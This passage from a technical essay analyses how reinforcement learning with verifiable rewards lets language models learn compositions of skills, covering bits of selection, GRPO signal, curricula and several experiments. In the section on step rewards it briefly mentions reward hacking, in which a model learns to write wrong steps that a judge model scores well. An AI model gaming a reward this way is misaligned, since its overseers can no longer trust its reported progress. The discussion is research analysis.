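A pass/fail reward with success probability p carries the most information on average, 1 bit, when p = 0.5. The average falls to 0.08 bits at p = 0.01, about 0.025 bits for the five-step chain, and about 2 × 10⁻⁵ bits at p = 2⁻²⁰. In that last case a success would carry 20 bits, but nearly every reward is a predictable zero. It therefore takes roughly a million rewards to supply 20 bits, which is also about how many attempts it takes to see one success.

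The rewarded text may be thousands of tokens long, but the model wrote it, so only the reward adds information from outside. A teacher's written solution, however, can contain the one-in-a-million idea, so a single example can supply what the model would otherwise need about a million attempts to find.

Rewards also carry little information when the model nearly always succeeds, again only 0.08 bits each at a success rate of 99%. Problems of medium difficulty are the most informative for training, and deep compositions that the model almost never gets right are among the least informative.

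### What the number of bits depends on

The number of bits a behaviour needs depends on a baseline, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, calls the default distribution. The string "hHtTkK" needs 34 bits if the baseline is random typing in upper and lower case, but only 2 if it is a model that already gives this answer in a quarter of its attempts. Yudkowsky made a similar point about people, who give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find them very hard.

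The count also changes with anything else that changes p, such as a looser description of the behaviour or a different prompt. Anyone who says training supplied 20 bits therefore has to state the behaviour, the prompt and the sampling settings.

A further difficulty is that adding up bits over many problems can overstate the selection needed, because one change to the model may solve them all. Suppose a model starts one output in 1,024 in a careful mode, in which it solves every problem, and otherwise solves none. Each problem then needs 10 bits of selection. But selecting on one problem, with those 10 bits, could find a change in the weights that makes the careful mode standard, and the model would then solve a thousand problems with no further selection. The KL divergences over the thousand prompts would still add up to 10,000 bits.

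A thousand unrelated passwords would have no such shortcut, because learning one doesn't help with the next. Compositions fall in between. In the Algebrarium experiment, practice on single operations made many different chains more reliable, so the chains shared at least part of what they needed. Yudkowsky illustrates the distinction with IBM's chess program Deep Blue. Its programmers only had to do the work of making it play good chess once, whereas the program had to search for good moves again in every game.

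### Training on a single example

An experiment with RLVR on one problem suggests how much a shared change can do. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. Training on their best single example, a geometry problem, raised its score on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems that included this example gave the same score.

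Another example asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70, but the answer in the dataset is 12.8. Among 128 outputs from the base model, 57.8% gave 12.7 or 12.70 and 6.3% gave 12.8. Making 12.8, the rewarded answer, certain therefore needed about 4 bits of selection. Training on this problem alone produced 184 more correct answers on the 500 problems in MATH500, raising the score to 72.8%.

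Four bits are enough to pick one option out of sixteen, but not to specify separate corrections for 184 problems. More samples would not help, since every reward came from the same test of whether the answer was 12.8. It is natural to infer from the scores that one change in the weights helped with many problems at once, though Wang, Yang and colleagues did not measure bits of selection on the test problems. They conclude that the ability to reason was already "buried in the base model".

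Their control experiments show that much of the change had little to do with reasoning:

| Treatment of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Sail problem with a worked solution in the prompt, no training | 59.0% |
| Training on the sail problem, rewarding the wrong answer "4" | 57.0% |
| Training on the sail problem, no reward, only a bonus for varied output | 63.4% |
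| Training on the sail problem, rewarding any readable final answer | 65.4% |
| Training on the sail problem, rewarding the answer 12.8 | 72.8% |

The researchers used test results to choose which stage of each training run to report, which somewhat inflates the scores after training, but the differences are still large. Rewarding any readable answer, right or wrong, produced 80% of the improvement. The base model put a final answer in the required box in only about 60% of its outputs. Missing boxes were not the whole problem, since a second grader that ignored missing boxes gave the base model almost the same score. About 40% of its outputs on this test ended in repetition, so it often failed to reach an answer. Training on one example could make the model more likely to stop repeating itself and finish on hundreds of problems.

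The remaining 7.4 percentage points are better evidence of improved reasoning. Training the model only on the cube root, the step it most often got "wrong", gave a score of 65.4%, the same as rewarding any readable answer, so the complete sail problem, with its several steps, was more useful. The model was already giving the rewarded answer, 12.8, nearly every time before step 100, but its average over six mathematics tests rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540, so the gain did not come only from making 12.8 more likely. The researchers credit part of this later gain to the bonus for varied output, which kept the model trying different solutions.

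Training also changed the model's behaviour on the sail problem, which it was trained on, by much more than the 4-bit minimum. By step 1,860 its solutions to that problem mixed correct calculations with gibberish in several languages, which the base model would have been extremely unlikely to write. Its answers to test problems remained readable.

Results for other models suggest that the size of the gain depends on which faults the base model has. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which repeated itself in only about 2% of its outputs, improved from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the sail problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which repeated itself in about 20% of its outputs, improved from 51.0% to 79.2%. The 7B model scored 75.4% without this training when its prompt included the sail problem and a worked solution. A better prompt may therefore have been enough for most of the MATH500 problems that training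 enabled it to solve.

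## How reward training can reach solutions the starting model never samples

Training with an outcome reward uses the model's own outputs, so it can't directly reinforce a composition the model never samples. It can still make that composition more likely by reinforcing something else, such as shorter chains of the same steps. Once the model sometimes succeeds with the full composition, training can reinforce it directly.

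### What failed attempts contribute

Training raises a problem's success probability p by moving the model's parameters along the gradient, the direction in which p grows fastest. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇p = Σ π(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x) = p × E[ ∇ log π(y | x) | y is correct ]

where the sum covers the correct outputs. The average on the right points towards making correct outputs more likely. The factor p in front makes the gradient tiny when success is rare, even for someone who could calculate it exactly.

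In practice, training estimates the gradient from samples. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) draws a group of G outputs for one problem and gives output i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

where r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of its rewards. Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. If one of eight outputs is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero (a small constant added to s avoids division by zero). Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, prove this and point out that the problems a model most needs to learn from are the ones that give it no signal. A KL penalty still acts on such a group, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes,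 but it contains no information about how to solve the problem.

Penalising every failed output equally would not help much, because the probability taken from the sampled failures would go to all the other outputs, and nearly all of those are wrong too.

A group is useful only if it contains both successes and failures. The probability of this, which *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives, is 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. It is highest at p = 0.5 and close to G × p when p is small. The table shows the chance of at least one success in a group of 8 outputs, in a batch of 256 such groups, and in 1,000 batches, if every problem has the same p and p does not change:

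| Success probability | One group (8 outputs) | One batch (2,048 outputs) | 1,000 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |
| 0.0024 | 1.9% | 99% | Practically 100% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.08% | 19% | Practically 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0008% | 0.2% | 87% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.000008% | 0.002% | 2% |

Direct training can therefore learn a five-step task when each step succeeds with probability 0.3. About 98% of the groups are wasted, but each batch still contains about five successes. At a success rate of 10⁻⁶ for the whole task, a long and expensive run would produce about two successes, too few to have much effect.

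### A ladder from depth two to depth five

Gradually longer chains avoid most of this waste. Suppose again that each step succeeds independently with probability 0.3, and that reliability gained at one depth carries over to the next. Training starts at depth two and moves up whenever the steps have become more reliable:

| Depth | Step success when the stage begins | Chain success | Groups of 8 with a success | The same groups if steps had stayed at 0.3 |
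|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 9% | 53% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 66% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 13% | 67% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 17% | 77% | 1.9% |

Every stage begins with enough successes to learn from, and the saving arises for the same reason as in staged selection. Deeper chains require more reliable steps. To keep a chain's success rate near 13% at depth n, the error rate per step has to fall to about 2/n, so steps must succeed 90% of the time at depth 20 and 98% at depth 100.

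The ladder could also start with single steps, where 94% of groups contain a success. In the Algebrarium experiment, practice on single operations alone made many longer chains common.

In a training set of mixed difficulty, easier problems can help a model learn harder ones, even if no one planned it that way. According to *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026), when a model never solves a problem, standard GRPO can make only indirect progress on it, through updates to shared weights from similar problems that the model sometimes solves. This may be how Qu's small Gemma model learned to solve new problems, though it had solved very few of its training problems beforehand.

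### Lengthening chains in practice

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, tested a ladder on school mathematics. They linked GSM8K problems so that each answer supplied a number for the next problem. In one chain, a babysitter's pay sets the price of a wallet, and the money still missing for the wallet sets the length of a letter. The model, Qwen2.5-3B Instruct, received a reward only for the last answer. It trained for 200 steps at each length from one to five. Three comparison runs used the same amount of computation, and all figures are percentages of correct answers in one attempt:

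| Training | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 | Length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Only length 1 | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Only length 5 | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Length 1 to 5 in order | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

If the steps were independent, a model that solves 82.8% of single problems would solve 69% of pairs and 57% of triples. The untrained model solved about half the predicted share of pairs, and training on single problems hardly helped. Motwani and colleagues therefore give each step a second factor, which is how reliably the model tracks and uses earlier results. On this view, the model has to train on long chains to become good at them.

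The ladder in the previous example is too optimistic for such a task, but each stage did prepare the model for the next. Training only on chains of up to length three raised success at length four from 6.7% to 15.6%.

The comparison runs are harder to interpret. At a success rate of 3.6%, a group of eight attempts contains a success about a quarter of the time, so rewards were not scarce enough to explain a decline in the run trained only on length five. The mixed run included the short problems and still did far worse than the untrained model at length two. Something other than missing rewards, such as unstable training, must have contributed.

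Motwani and colleagues also analyse a simplified model in which each depth has its own parameters. The number of outputs needed for a reliable update grows exponentially with chain length if training uses only full-length chains, but only in proportion to length if the model masters each depth before moving to the next. They assume that the model does not forget earlier stages and that the gradient does not shrink too fast as a step nears mastery.

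On chains of six, seven and eight problems, which none of the runs had trained on, the staged model solved 3.5%, 3.2% and 2.2% in one attempt, compared with 0%, 0.8% and 0% for the untrained model. The staged model still solved more with 128 attempts per problem, and Motwani and colleagues conclude that it had learned new skills. However, a model that solves a chain once in a thousand attempts would usually fail all 128, so the result does not show how rare the solutions were before training.

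### Chains made from problems that have become too easy

Groups in which every output is correct also have zero advantages. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *Composition-RL* that these groups became a larger problem during ordinary training than groups with no correct outputs. On 12,000 problems from MATH, a competition mathematics set, the share that Qwen3-4B-Base solved in every attempt rose from almost zero to about 75%, while about 5% remained unsolved.

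Linking easy problems in pairs made them harder. In one example, the first problem asks for the sum of the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. The composed version calls this sum X, states that Y is 6 less than X, and puts Y in place of a 1 in a second problem. Because Y equals 1, the composed problem has the same answer as the second problem, so no one has to write a new solution. A language model rewrote the problems and checked the results, which gave about 199,000 pairs.

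| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024 | Average over six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single problems | 23.3% | 28.1% |
| 12,000 pairs | 27.3% | 30.3% |
| Triples only | 26.1% | 29.8% |
| Singles, then pairs | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| Singles, then pairs, then triples | 37.9% | 36.4% |

Each stage continued from the previous one, so part of the staged runs' advantage may come from longer training. Comparisons that use the same number of problems are better evidence about composition itself. The model averaged 24.8% after training on two problems simply placed one after the other, and 28.0% after training in which it was told the intermediate value. It benefited only when it had to find the first result and use it. Larger models also gained from pairs, and the average for a 30-billion-parameter model rose from 29.2% to 39.7% on the full set.

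Training on pairs of composed problems also improved performance on triples. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 40% of the depth-three test problems correctly after training on single problems, and 69% after training on pairs instead. For the three larger models, the figure rose from between 46% and 70% to between 74% and 80%. These are large gains at a depth the models had not trained on, but correct solutions were already common after training on single problems, so the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning can find extremely rare solutions.

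### Rewards for steps, partial solutions and joined attempts

Rewarding each correct step also lets a model start learning before it has completed the whole task. In the five-step chain with a 0.3 chance of success at each step, 94% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong first steps, so training can start with the first step immediately. In their simplified model, Motwani and colleagues find that training with step rewards needs about as many samples as a ladder does. But the steps can be hard to judge. If a second language model scores them, the trained model may learn to write wrong steps that score well. *VeriGate* warns of this danger, known as reward hacking, in methods that replace the final check with the sum of step scores.

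Giving the model part of a teacher's solution can also raise its success rate. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) puts the beginning of a reference solution into the prompt and adjusts how much it includes until the model succeeds at a chosen rate. *AutoScaffold* (2026) recommends hints that raise the success rate from near zero towards one half but still leave the model to solve a substantial part of the problem.

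Reward training can use partial solutions to work backward from the last step. If the prompt supplies the first four of five steps, the model has to get only the last one right, which it does with probability 0.3. If training raises this to 0.7 and the prompt then supplies only three steps, the model's chance of finishing is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. When this process is repeated, the model starts at 15% with two steps supplied, 10% with one, and 7% with none. Without the earlier stages, its chance of completing all five steps would be 0.24%.

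The method depends on the model being able to produce the supplied steps itself. Training adjusts the probabilities of what the model writes, not of what the prompt contains. If the first step is an idea the model produces once in a million attempts, training the model to continue from it may leave the idea just as rare.

If a program can recognise and restore intermediate states, it can also combine parts of different attempts. TROPIC, a method from Asadulaev and colleagues, records the states that a model has reached. When one attempt reaches a state and another finds a successful route from that same state, TROPIC joins the two, checks the result and trains the model on it. The model can therefore learn from a solution it never wrote in a single attempt. On four tasks, including Countdown and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, TROPIC beat the strongest comparison method by up to 16 percentage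 points. But it can only join attempts that reach the same state. In ordinary written reasoning, the state is the whole text so far, so separate attempts rarely share one after the first few words.

They also give an example of how ordinary training can remove parts that a future composition would need. Suppose A and B each appear in 30% of outputs and both earn a reward. Training may raise A to 90% of outputs and reduce B to 5%. The average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.95, but the chance that at least one of twenty outputs includes B falls from 99.9% to 64%.

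### When an outcome reward favours the right steps

Even frequent rewards do not guarantee that a model learns the right composition. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study a model that already has a fixed set of operations and only has to learn which one to use at each step. A checker sees only the end result. For each step s and operation j, they define the task-advantage ratio

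ρ = P(success | the model uses j at step s) / P(success | it uses something else at step s)

They prove that the average change in the model's preference for the operation is proportional to

P(j at step s | success) × (1 − P(j at step s)) × (1 − 1/ρ)

The first two factors affect only the speed. The last factor is positive if using the operation makes success more likely (ρ above 1) and negative if it makes success less likely.

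Their condition for learning is that, at every step, the correct operation has a ratio of at least 1 + α for some fixed α > 0, and every other operation has a ratio below 1. This must hold for the starting model and for every policy that is at least as likely as the starting model to choose the correct operation at each step. The number of training rounds then grows roughly with the square of the chain's length and with 1 + 1/α. It is larger still if the starting model rarely chooses the correct operations.

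Composition-RL seems to come close to this condition. Among the outputs Xu and colleagues analysed, only 0.43% had a wrong intermediate value but a correct final answer, so a correct first step made a large difference to the reward.

Even with this result, finding successes can still take many samples. Barzilai and colleagues train only on correct outputs and sample until they have them, but their count of training rounds does not include this sampling. In one of their examples, a chain survives each wrong step with probability λ, which gives α = (1 − λ)/λ if λ is the same at every step. Lowering λ makes each step matter more, so each success gives a clearer signal, but it also makes successes rarer. For a 20-step chain and a model that chooses correctly 30% of the time, λ = 0.5 gives α = 1 and about one success in 5,500 attempts, while λ = 0.1 gives α = 9 and about one success in 400 million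 attempts.

In their parity example, successes are common and almost useless. The input is a row of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of a hidden subset of them. The model goes through the row and decides for each number whether to include it. Any wrong subset still gives the right answer half the time. A correct decision about one number therefore raises the success rate only if all the other decisions happen to be correct too. For a model that decides at random, this gives

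α = 1 / 2^(d−1)

With five numbers, a correct decision raises the success rate from 50% to 53%. With twenty, the increase is only about one in a million, so detecting it would take trillions of attempts. Barzilai and colleagues think ordinary reasoning problems are rarely like this, because wrong steps usually make a right answer less likely.

The quality of the base model can decide which solution training finds. In another example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits. The checker always accepts 1, 1, but accepts 2, 2 only when the prompt is 1. If the model initially writes 1 with probability p₀ at each position, an answer starting with 1 succeeds with probability p₀, and one starting with 2 succeeds with probability (1 − p₀)/2. When p₀ is above 1/3, the first probability is larger, and training with very large batches leads the model to write 1,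 1, which always succeeds. When p₀ is below 1/3, the same training leads it to write 2, 2, which succeeds half the time.

At p₀ = 0.3, the base model writes the perfect solution in 9% of its attempts, but training makes that solution disappear. Practical support therefore does not ensure that reinforcement learning will amplify a solution. However, the example makes a strong simplification: the model's choice depends only on the position, whereas a language model could learn to treat the two prompts differently.

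### What the base model contributes to the search

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask whether a cleverer search could make up for a poor base model. They measure the base model by a coverage coefficient, the largest value of

π*(y | x) / π(y | x)

over all prompts and outputs, where π* is the best policy under a KL penalty. If π* is simply the base model conditioned on success, the coefficient is 1/p, or about 410 for the five-step chain.

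The SpannerSampling paper counts the outputs an algorithm draws separately from those it sends to the checker. SpannerSampling keeps the second number small, even when coverage is poor, by checking only outputs that differ in informative ways from those it has already checked. But in the worst case, the number of outputs that any algorithm in the paper's framework draws must grow with the coverage coefficient, up to a limit set by the KL penalty, unless the algorithm checks a substantial share of all possible outputs.

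The proof uses a single hidden output that earns a high reward. An algorithm can sample from the base model until that output appears, or it can try different parameter settings until one makes the output likely. The time needed for the second search grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

This lower bound is consistent with the success of ladders, because its proof involves only one prompt and so offers no easier problems to learn from. Foster and colleagues also show that exploring step by step can replace coverage of whole outputs with coverage of single tokens. In the five-step chain, the corresponding reduction would be from a factor of 410 for the whole solution to 3.3 for each step. The step-by-step result needs further assumptions about the form of the best policy, which let the algorithm learn which partial outputs are promising. Their results concern a simple class of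 models with fixed features, and it isn't clear how far they apply to full training of a language model.

### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai and colleagues combined a curriculum with a small amount of teaching. They worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and a training set of about 1,950 mathematics problems. Each of three rounds had the same stages:

1. Draw up to 256 outputs per problem, three times over, to find out which problems the model solves easily, rarely or never.
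2. Have a stronger model write solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near the limit, and train the model to imitate them.
3. Run ordinary GRPO on a range of problems that is hard but still yields successes.

They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Averaged over models and tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Summed over the five models, the number of test problems unsolved after 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 of the original 538 but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, a difference too large to be due to chance.

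The size of the change on each problem is less certain. Cai and colleagues calculate that a model can fail a problem 256 times and still have a success probability of just over 1% per attempt. A rise from 0.1% to 1% would be enough for the model to solve most such problems at least once in 256 attempts.

Some of the base scores are also surprisingly low. A DeepSeek model made for long reasoning solved 15.2% of MATH500 in one attempt, compared with 49.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Formatting problems or a length limit may have kept many solutions from being counted. If so, training could have raised the scores by teaching the models to finish and present their answers.

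### Whether the skill came from the teacher

The teacher's solutions could not have contained the answers to the 226 test problems, because they were for other problems, and each model received at most 103 of them. They could have taught the models new mathematical methods. They could also have taught habits, since the teacher's instructions asked for checking the work halfway through, considering an alternative approach and putting the final answer in a box. If they mostly taught habits, they mainly helped the models use methods they already had.

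Cai and colleagues say the model gained new reasoning patterns from the teacher and reinforcement learning then made them stable. Their main comparison, between the full procedure and ordinary RLVR, cannot separate the teacher's contribution from the curriculum's. Two further runs would help. One would use the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, and the other would replace the teacher's solutions with the model's own rare successes. The second run is feasible for many of the selected problems because the model had already solved them at least once in 256 attempts.

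Bits of selection offer a rough way to divide the credit for solving a single problem between a hint and the model. A success probability of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits. A hint that raises it to one in a hundred supplies about 13 of those bits and leaves nearly 7 to the model, while a hint that raises it to one half supplies about 19. But general advice, such as to check each step, could supply as many bits as a hint that gives away the key idea. Trying the same hint on unrelated problems can distinguish the two, because only the general advice should still help.

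The case for an outside source is weaker in Motwani and colleagues' experiment with chained problems and in Composition-RL. In both, people or programs chose the problems, supplied the answers and decided the order, but the model wrote every solution that earned a reward.

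## Synthetic tasks in which reinforcement learning exceeded the base model's reach

On ordinary benchmarks, base models solve most problems within a feasible number of attempts, which leaves training little room to add anything. Some researchers therefore invent tasks that the model can't have seen in pretraining. They know what the primitives are, because they taught them to the model, and can test each one separately. They can also lengthen a chain of skills without adding new knowledge, which is hard in school mathematics. But invented tasks are simpler than real ones. Gains on them can prove that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reach, but not that it often does so in practice.

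### Learning to chain functions from pairs

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in two stages. For the first stage, they generated 50,000 problems, each applying one of their 25 string functions. The model saw the function's code and wrote ten answers to each problem. They dropped the problems it always solved and kept its roughly 116,000 correct answers to the rest. They then deleted the code from the prompts and trained the model to reproduce these answers, so that it had to memorise what each function did. Training a model to imitate its own correct outputs is called rejection fine-tuning. The resulting model is the base model for the second stage.

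In the second stage, Yuan and colleagues split the functions into two groups. They trained the model on chains of two functions from one group and tested it on functions from the other. Only a correct final string earned a reward. The model wrote 16 outputs per training problem, and the algorithm skipped problems on which all 16 were right or all were wrong.

After this training, the model solved 64% of new pairs. Its success rate rose from about 5% to about 30% at depth three, which it had never practised, and from 1% to 15% at depth four. Reinforcement learning on single functions alone produced almost none of this gain.

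Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs worked far worse than reinforcement learning. Over several rounds, the model wrote answers and then learned to imitate the correct ones. It reached only 15% on new pairs and never exceeded 2.6% at depth three. The reinforcement learning runs began from the same model and started at 5% at that depth, so imitation may have made the model worse at longer chains. Reinforcement learning also makes failed outputs less likely, which could matter a great deal if most failures come from one recurring mistake.

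Most of the base model's errors came from two recurring mistakes. Yuan and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the answers at depth three by type of error. More than half of the base model's answers ignored the chain of functions, for example by analysing only one of them, and more than a third misread how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, none of the answers ignored the chain and 28% were correct. The most common error, at 55%, was now a mistake in carrying out a single function.

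The first stage may have made the model more likely to ignore the chain, because all 116,000 examples in that stage applied just one function. If so, reinforcement learning partly undid a side effect of the earlier fine-tuning, and a prompt containing a worked example of a chain might have partly undone it too.

Reinforcement learning on string problems also improved performance on a different task. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of both the string task and Countdown, the puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target, then used reinforcement learning on string problems only. On Countdown puzzles with three numbers, the model succeeded in about 17% of attempts before this training and 35% after it. With four numbers, its success rate rose from almost zero to about 6%. A model trained on chains of string functions but not on the basics of Countdown failed completely. Only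 the four-number result concerns solutions that were rare beforehand, since the base model already succeeded in about one in six attempts with three numbers.

### What a starting rate of 5% means

The base model solved depth-three problems in 5% of its attempts on average over 256 test problems, but it did much worse on some of them. If it had solved every problem at the 5% rate, it would almost certainly have solved any given one within 128 attempts, and few people would call the solutions absent.

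Yuan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning exceeded the base model's reach by giving the base and trained models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. At depths one and two, the trained model's lead shrank as attempts increased, as it did in Yue and colleagues' benchmarks, but at depths three to six the lead grew. At depth five, it rose from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024, or about 64 of the 256 problems.

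At depth three, the trained model led the base model by about 25 points with one attempt, and by more with 1,024. The base model must therefore have failed to solve more than a quarter of the problems in 1,024 attempts. By the rule of three, its success probability on each of those problems is probably below 0.3%, so its average of 5% must come mostly from easier ones.

Some of those problems may have been easy because part of the chain did nothing. One of the 25 functions removes characters that aren't letters, and another removes adjacent repeats. Both leave a string such as "kqz" unchanged, so a model that ignores them still gives the right answer. The 5% may therefore overstate how often the base model composed three functions.

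The trained model's lead can grow with more attempts, however, even when the base model's success probability is above zero. For example, if training raises the success probability of every problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the trained model's lead is 0.09 percentage points with one attempt and 54 points with 1,000. By 100,000 attempts, both models solve practically every problem, so the lead almost disappears.

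Yuan and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that training brought many compositions within reach of about a thousand samples. It can't show whether the base model's chance of solving them was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 billion. Training also didn't have to find any of these rare solutions by chance. It rewarded only compositions of two skills, which the base model could often solve when given many attempts, and performance on longer chains improved as well.

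### Countdown puzzles with more numbers

A composition can be new because it is deeper than familiar ones, or because it has a familiar length but arranges its steps in an unfamiliar way. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tested both kinds of novelty on Countdown. The puzzle is well known, so it will have appeared in models' pretraining data, but a program can generate new puzzles and classify every solution.

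The classification replaces numbers with letters and merges expressions that amount to the same calculation. For instance, 9/3 + 1 and 8/4 + 3 both have the pattern A/B + C. There are 18 patterns for three numbers, 96 for four, 558 for five and 3,494 for six. Earlier Countdown datasets consist mostly of addition and subtraction, because random products and quotients rarely give a whole number below 100. Park and colleagues instead built roughly equal numbers of puzzles from each pattern.

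They trained three Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on puzzles with three and four numbers only. Each cell in the table gives the share of puzzles that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts, before and then after training:

| Numbers in the puzzle | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42%, 100% | 66%, 100% | 88%, 100% |
| 4 | 0%, 93% | 20%, 94% | 36%, 98% |
| 5 | 2%, 68% | 3%, 68% | 8%, 75% |
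| 6 | 1%, 41% | 0%, 45% | 2%, 45% |

A model can fail a puzzle in all 32 attempts and still have a 9% chance of solving it on each attempt. Averages over thousands of outputs are more precise. On puzzles with five numbers, every base model succeeded in fewer than 0.5% of its attempts, compared with between 36% and 46% after training. Park and colleagues add that the few successes before training look like luck, since the base models tended to try one expression after another until they ran out of space.

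Limits on output length may also have lowered some of the base scores. The smallest model solved 2% of the puzzles with five numbers but none with four, although four should be easier. Its outputs could be twice as long on the puzzles with five numbers, which may have let it make more guesses.

### Patterns left out of training

For the second test, Park and colleagues removed the pattern A/B + C from the training puzzles, along with 14 four-number patterns that contain it or reduce to it once part of the calculation is done. They compared the base and trained models on test puzzles built from all the patterns, including the 15 they had removed. Each model wrote 1,024 outputs per puzzle, of up to 2,048 tokens each. The total token limit per puzzle was 512 times the limit during training, when a model wrote four outputs of up to 1,024 tokens each.

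The test had ten puzzles for each pattern, so each model wrote 10,240 outputs on the puzzles built from any one pattern. The last two columns count the outputs that solved one of these ten puzzles with the pattern in question:

| Removed pattern | Uses by the base model on any puzzle | Correct uses on its own puzzles, base model | Correct uses on its own puzzles, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
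| A/B + C | 1,335 | 127 | 5,631 |
| A/B + C/D | 914 | 24 | 7,159 |
| (A − B)/C + D | 11,018 | 107 | 269 |
| A/(B + C) + D | 18 | 0 | 619 |
| (A/B + C)/D | 29 | 0 | 21 |

Across all 15 patterns, correct uses rose from 0.3% to 20% of outputs. The base model could write every pattern, and it wrote (A − B)/C + D more than 11,000 times, but it seldom picked a pattern that fitted the puzzle. Park and colleagues conclude that the model had at most a very weak ability to decide when to use each pattern. Training mostly improved how the model chose steps rather than how it carried them out.

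For three patterns, the base model produced no correct use in 10,240 outputs, so the average probability of a correct use was below about 0.03%. Training raised the rate to 6% for one pattern and 4% for another, but only to 0.2% for the third. These counts include only solutions that use the given pattern. A puzzle built from A/(B + C) + D may have other solutions, and the base model could have found one of those.

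The claim that the model had no training on the removed patterns is also somewhat doubtful, because the reward accepted any correct expression. A puzzle built from a permitted pattern can sometimes be solved with a removed one, and training would have rewarded that solution. The trained model often used the removed patterns on puzzles built from other patterns, so it may have done the same during training.

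Some solutions were harder to learn than others of the same depth. In A/(B − C/D), the model has to write the division sign before it has worked out the three-number expression that follows. In (A − B/C)/D, it writes the three-number expression first. After training, the smallest model was right 61% of the time when it used division patterns of the first kind and 77% of the time when it used the second. It was right 88% of the time with patterns that split the numbers into two pairs, which need one less level of nesting. Park and colleagues suspected that the first kind was harder because the model had to choose an operation too early. When they trained a model to write each operation before both of its parts, as in div(sub(A, B), C), every pattern required planning ahead, and the difference between the first two kinds mostly disappeared.

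Training on hard patterns also helped. A readable answer earned a tenth of the full reward even if it was wrong, and small models tended to get stuck giving readable wrong answers. Park and colleagues ran the smallest model three times on each of several selections of patterns. It stayed stuck in every run when they trained it on three-number puzzles alone, or when they left out the hard patterns with the long part last. When they trained it only on four-number puzzles, it got past this stage in all three runs, even though it had solved almost none of the four-number test puzzles beforehand. Starting with the easiest problems is therefore not always the best way to begin training.

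### Equal starting scores, unequal gains

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that two models with the same score before reinforcement learning benefited from it very differently, which suggests that success probability is not all that matters. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise some facts from biographies of fictional people and gave other facts only in the prompt. A typical question asks what the business partner of a company's new chief editor does for a living. The prompt identifies the editor, and the model has to recall the partner from training.

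Cheng and colleagues prepared models for such mixed questions in two ways. One model learned from questions that needed only recall and questions that needed only reading. The other learned from the mixed questions directly. Before any reinforcement learning, they answered these shares of new mixed questions correctly:

| Preparation | Familiar sequence of relations | New sequence of familiar relations | A relation not in any training question |
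|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and reading separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Mixed questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

Direct practice worked well on familiar sequences but poorly on new relations. To make a fair comparison, Cheng and colleagues then trained other models on only 10% or 20% of the mixed questions, so that they scored about the same as the model that had learned the skills separately. All of these models then received the same reinforcement learning on 12,800 mixed questions. The model with separate skills nearly doubled its scores, while those trained on mixed questions barely improved. Models that had learned only recall or only reading also failed to generalise well.

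This result counts against any definition of "latent" based only on success probability. Two models could have the same probability of producing a correct answer, but a similar amount of training made that answer common in only one of them. The experiment suggests that the difference came from the primitives they had learned.

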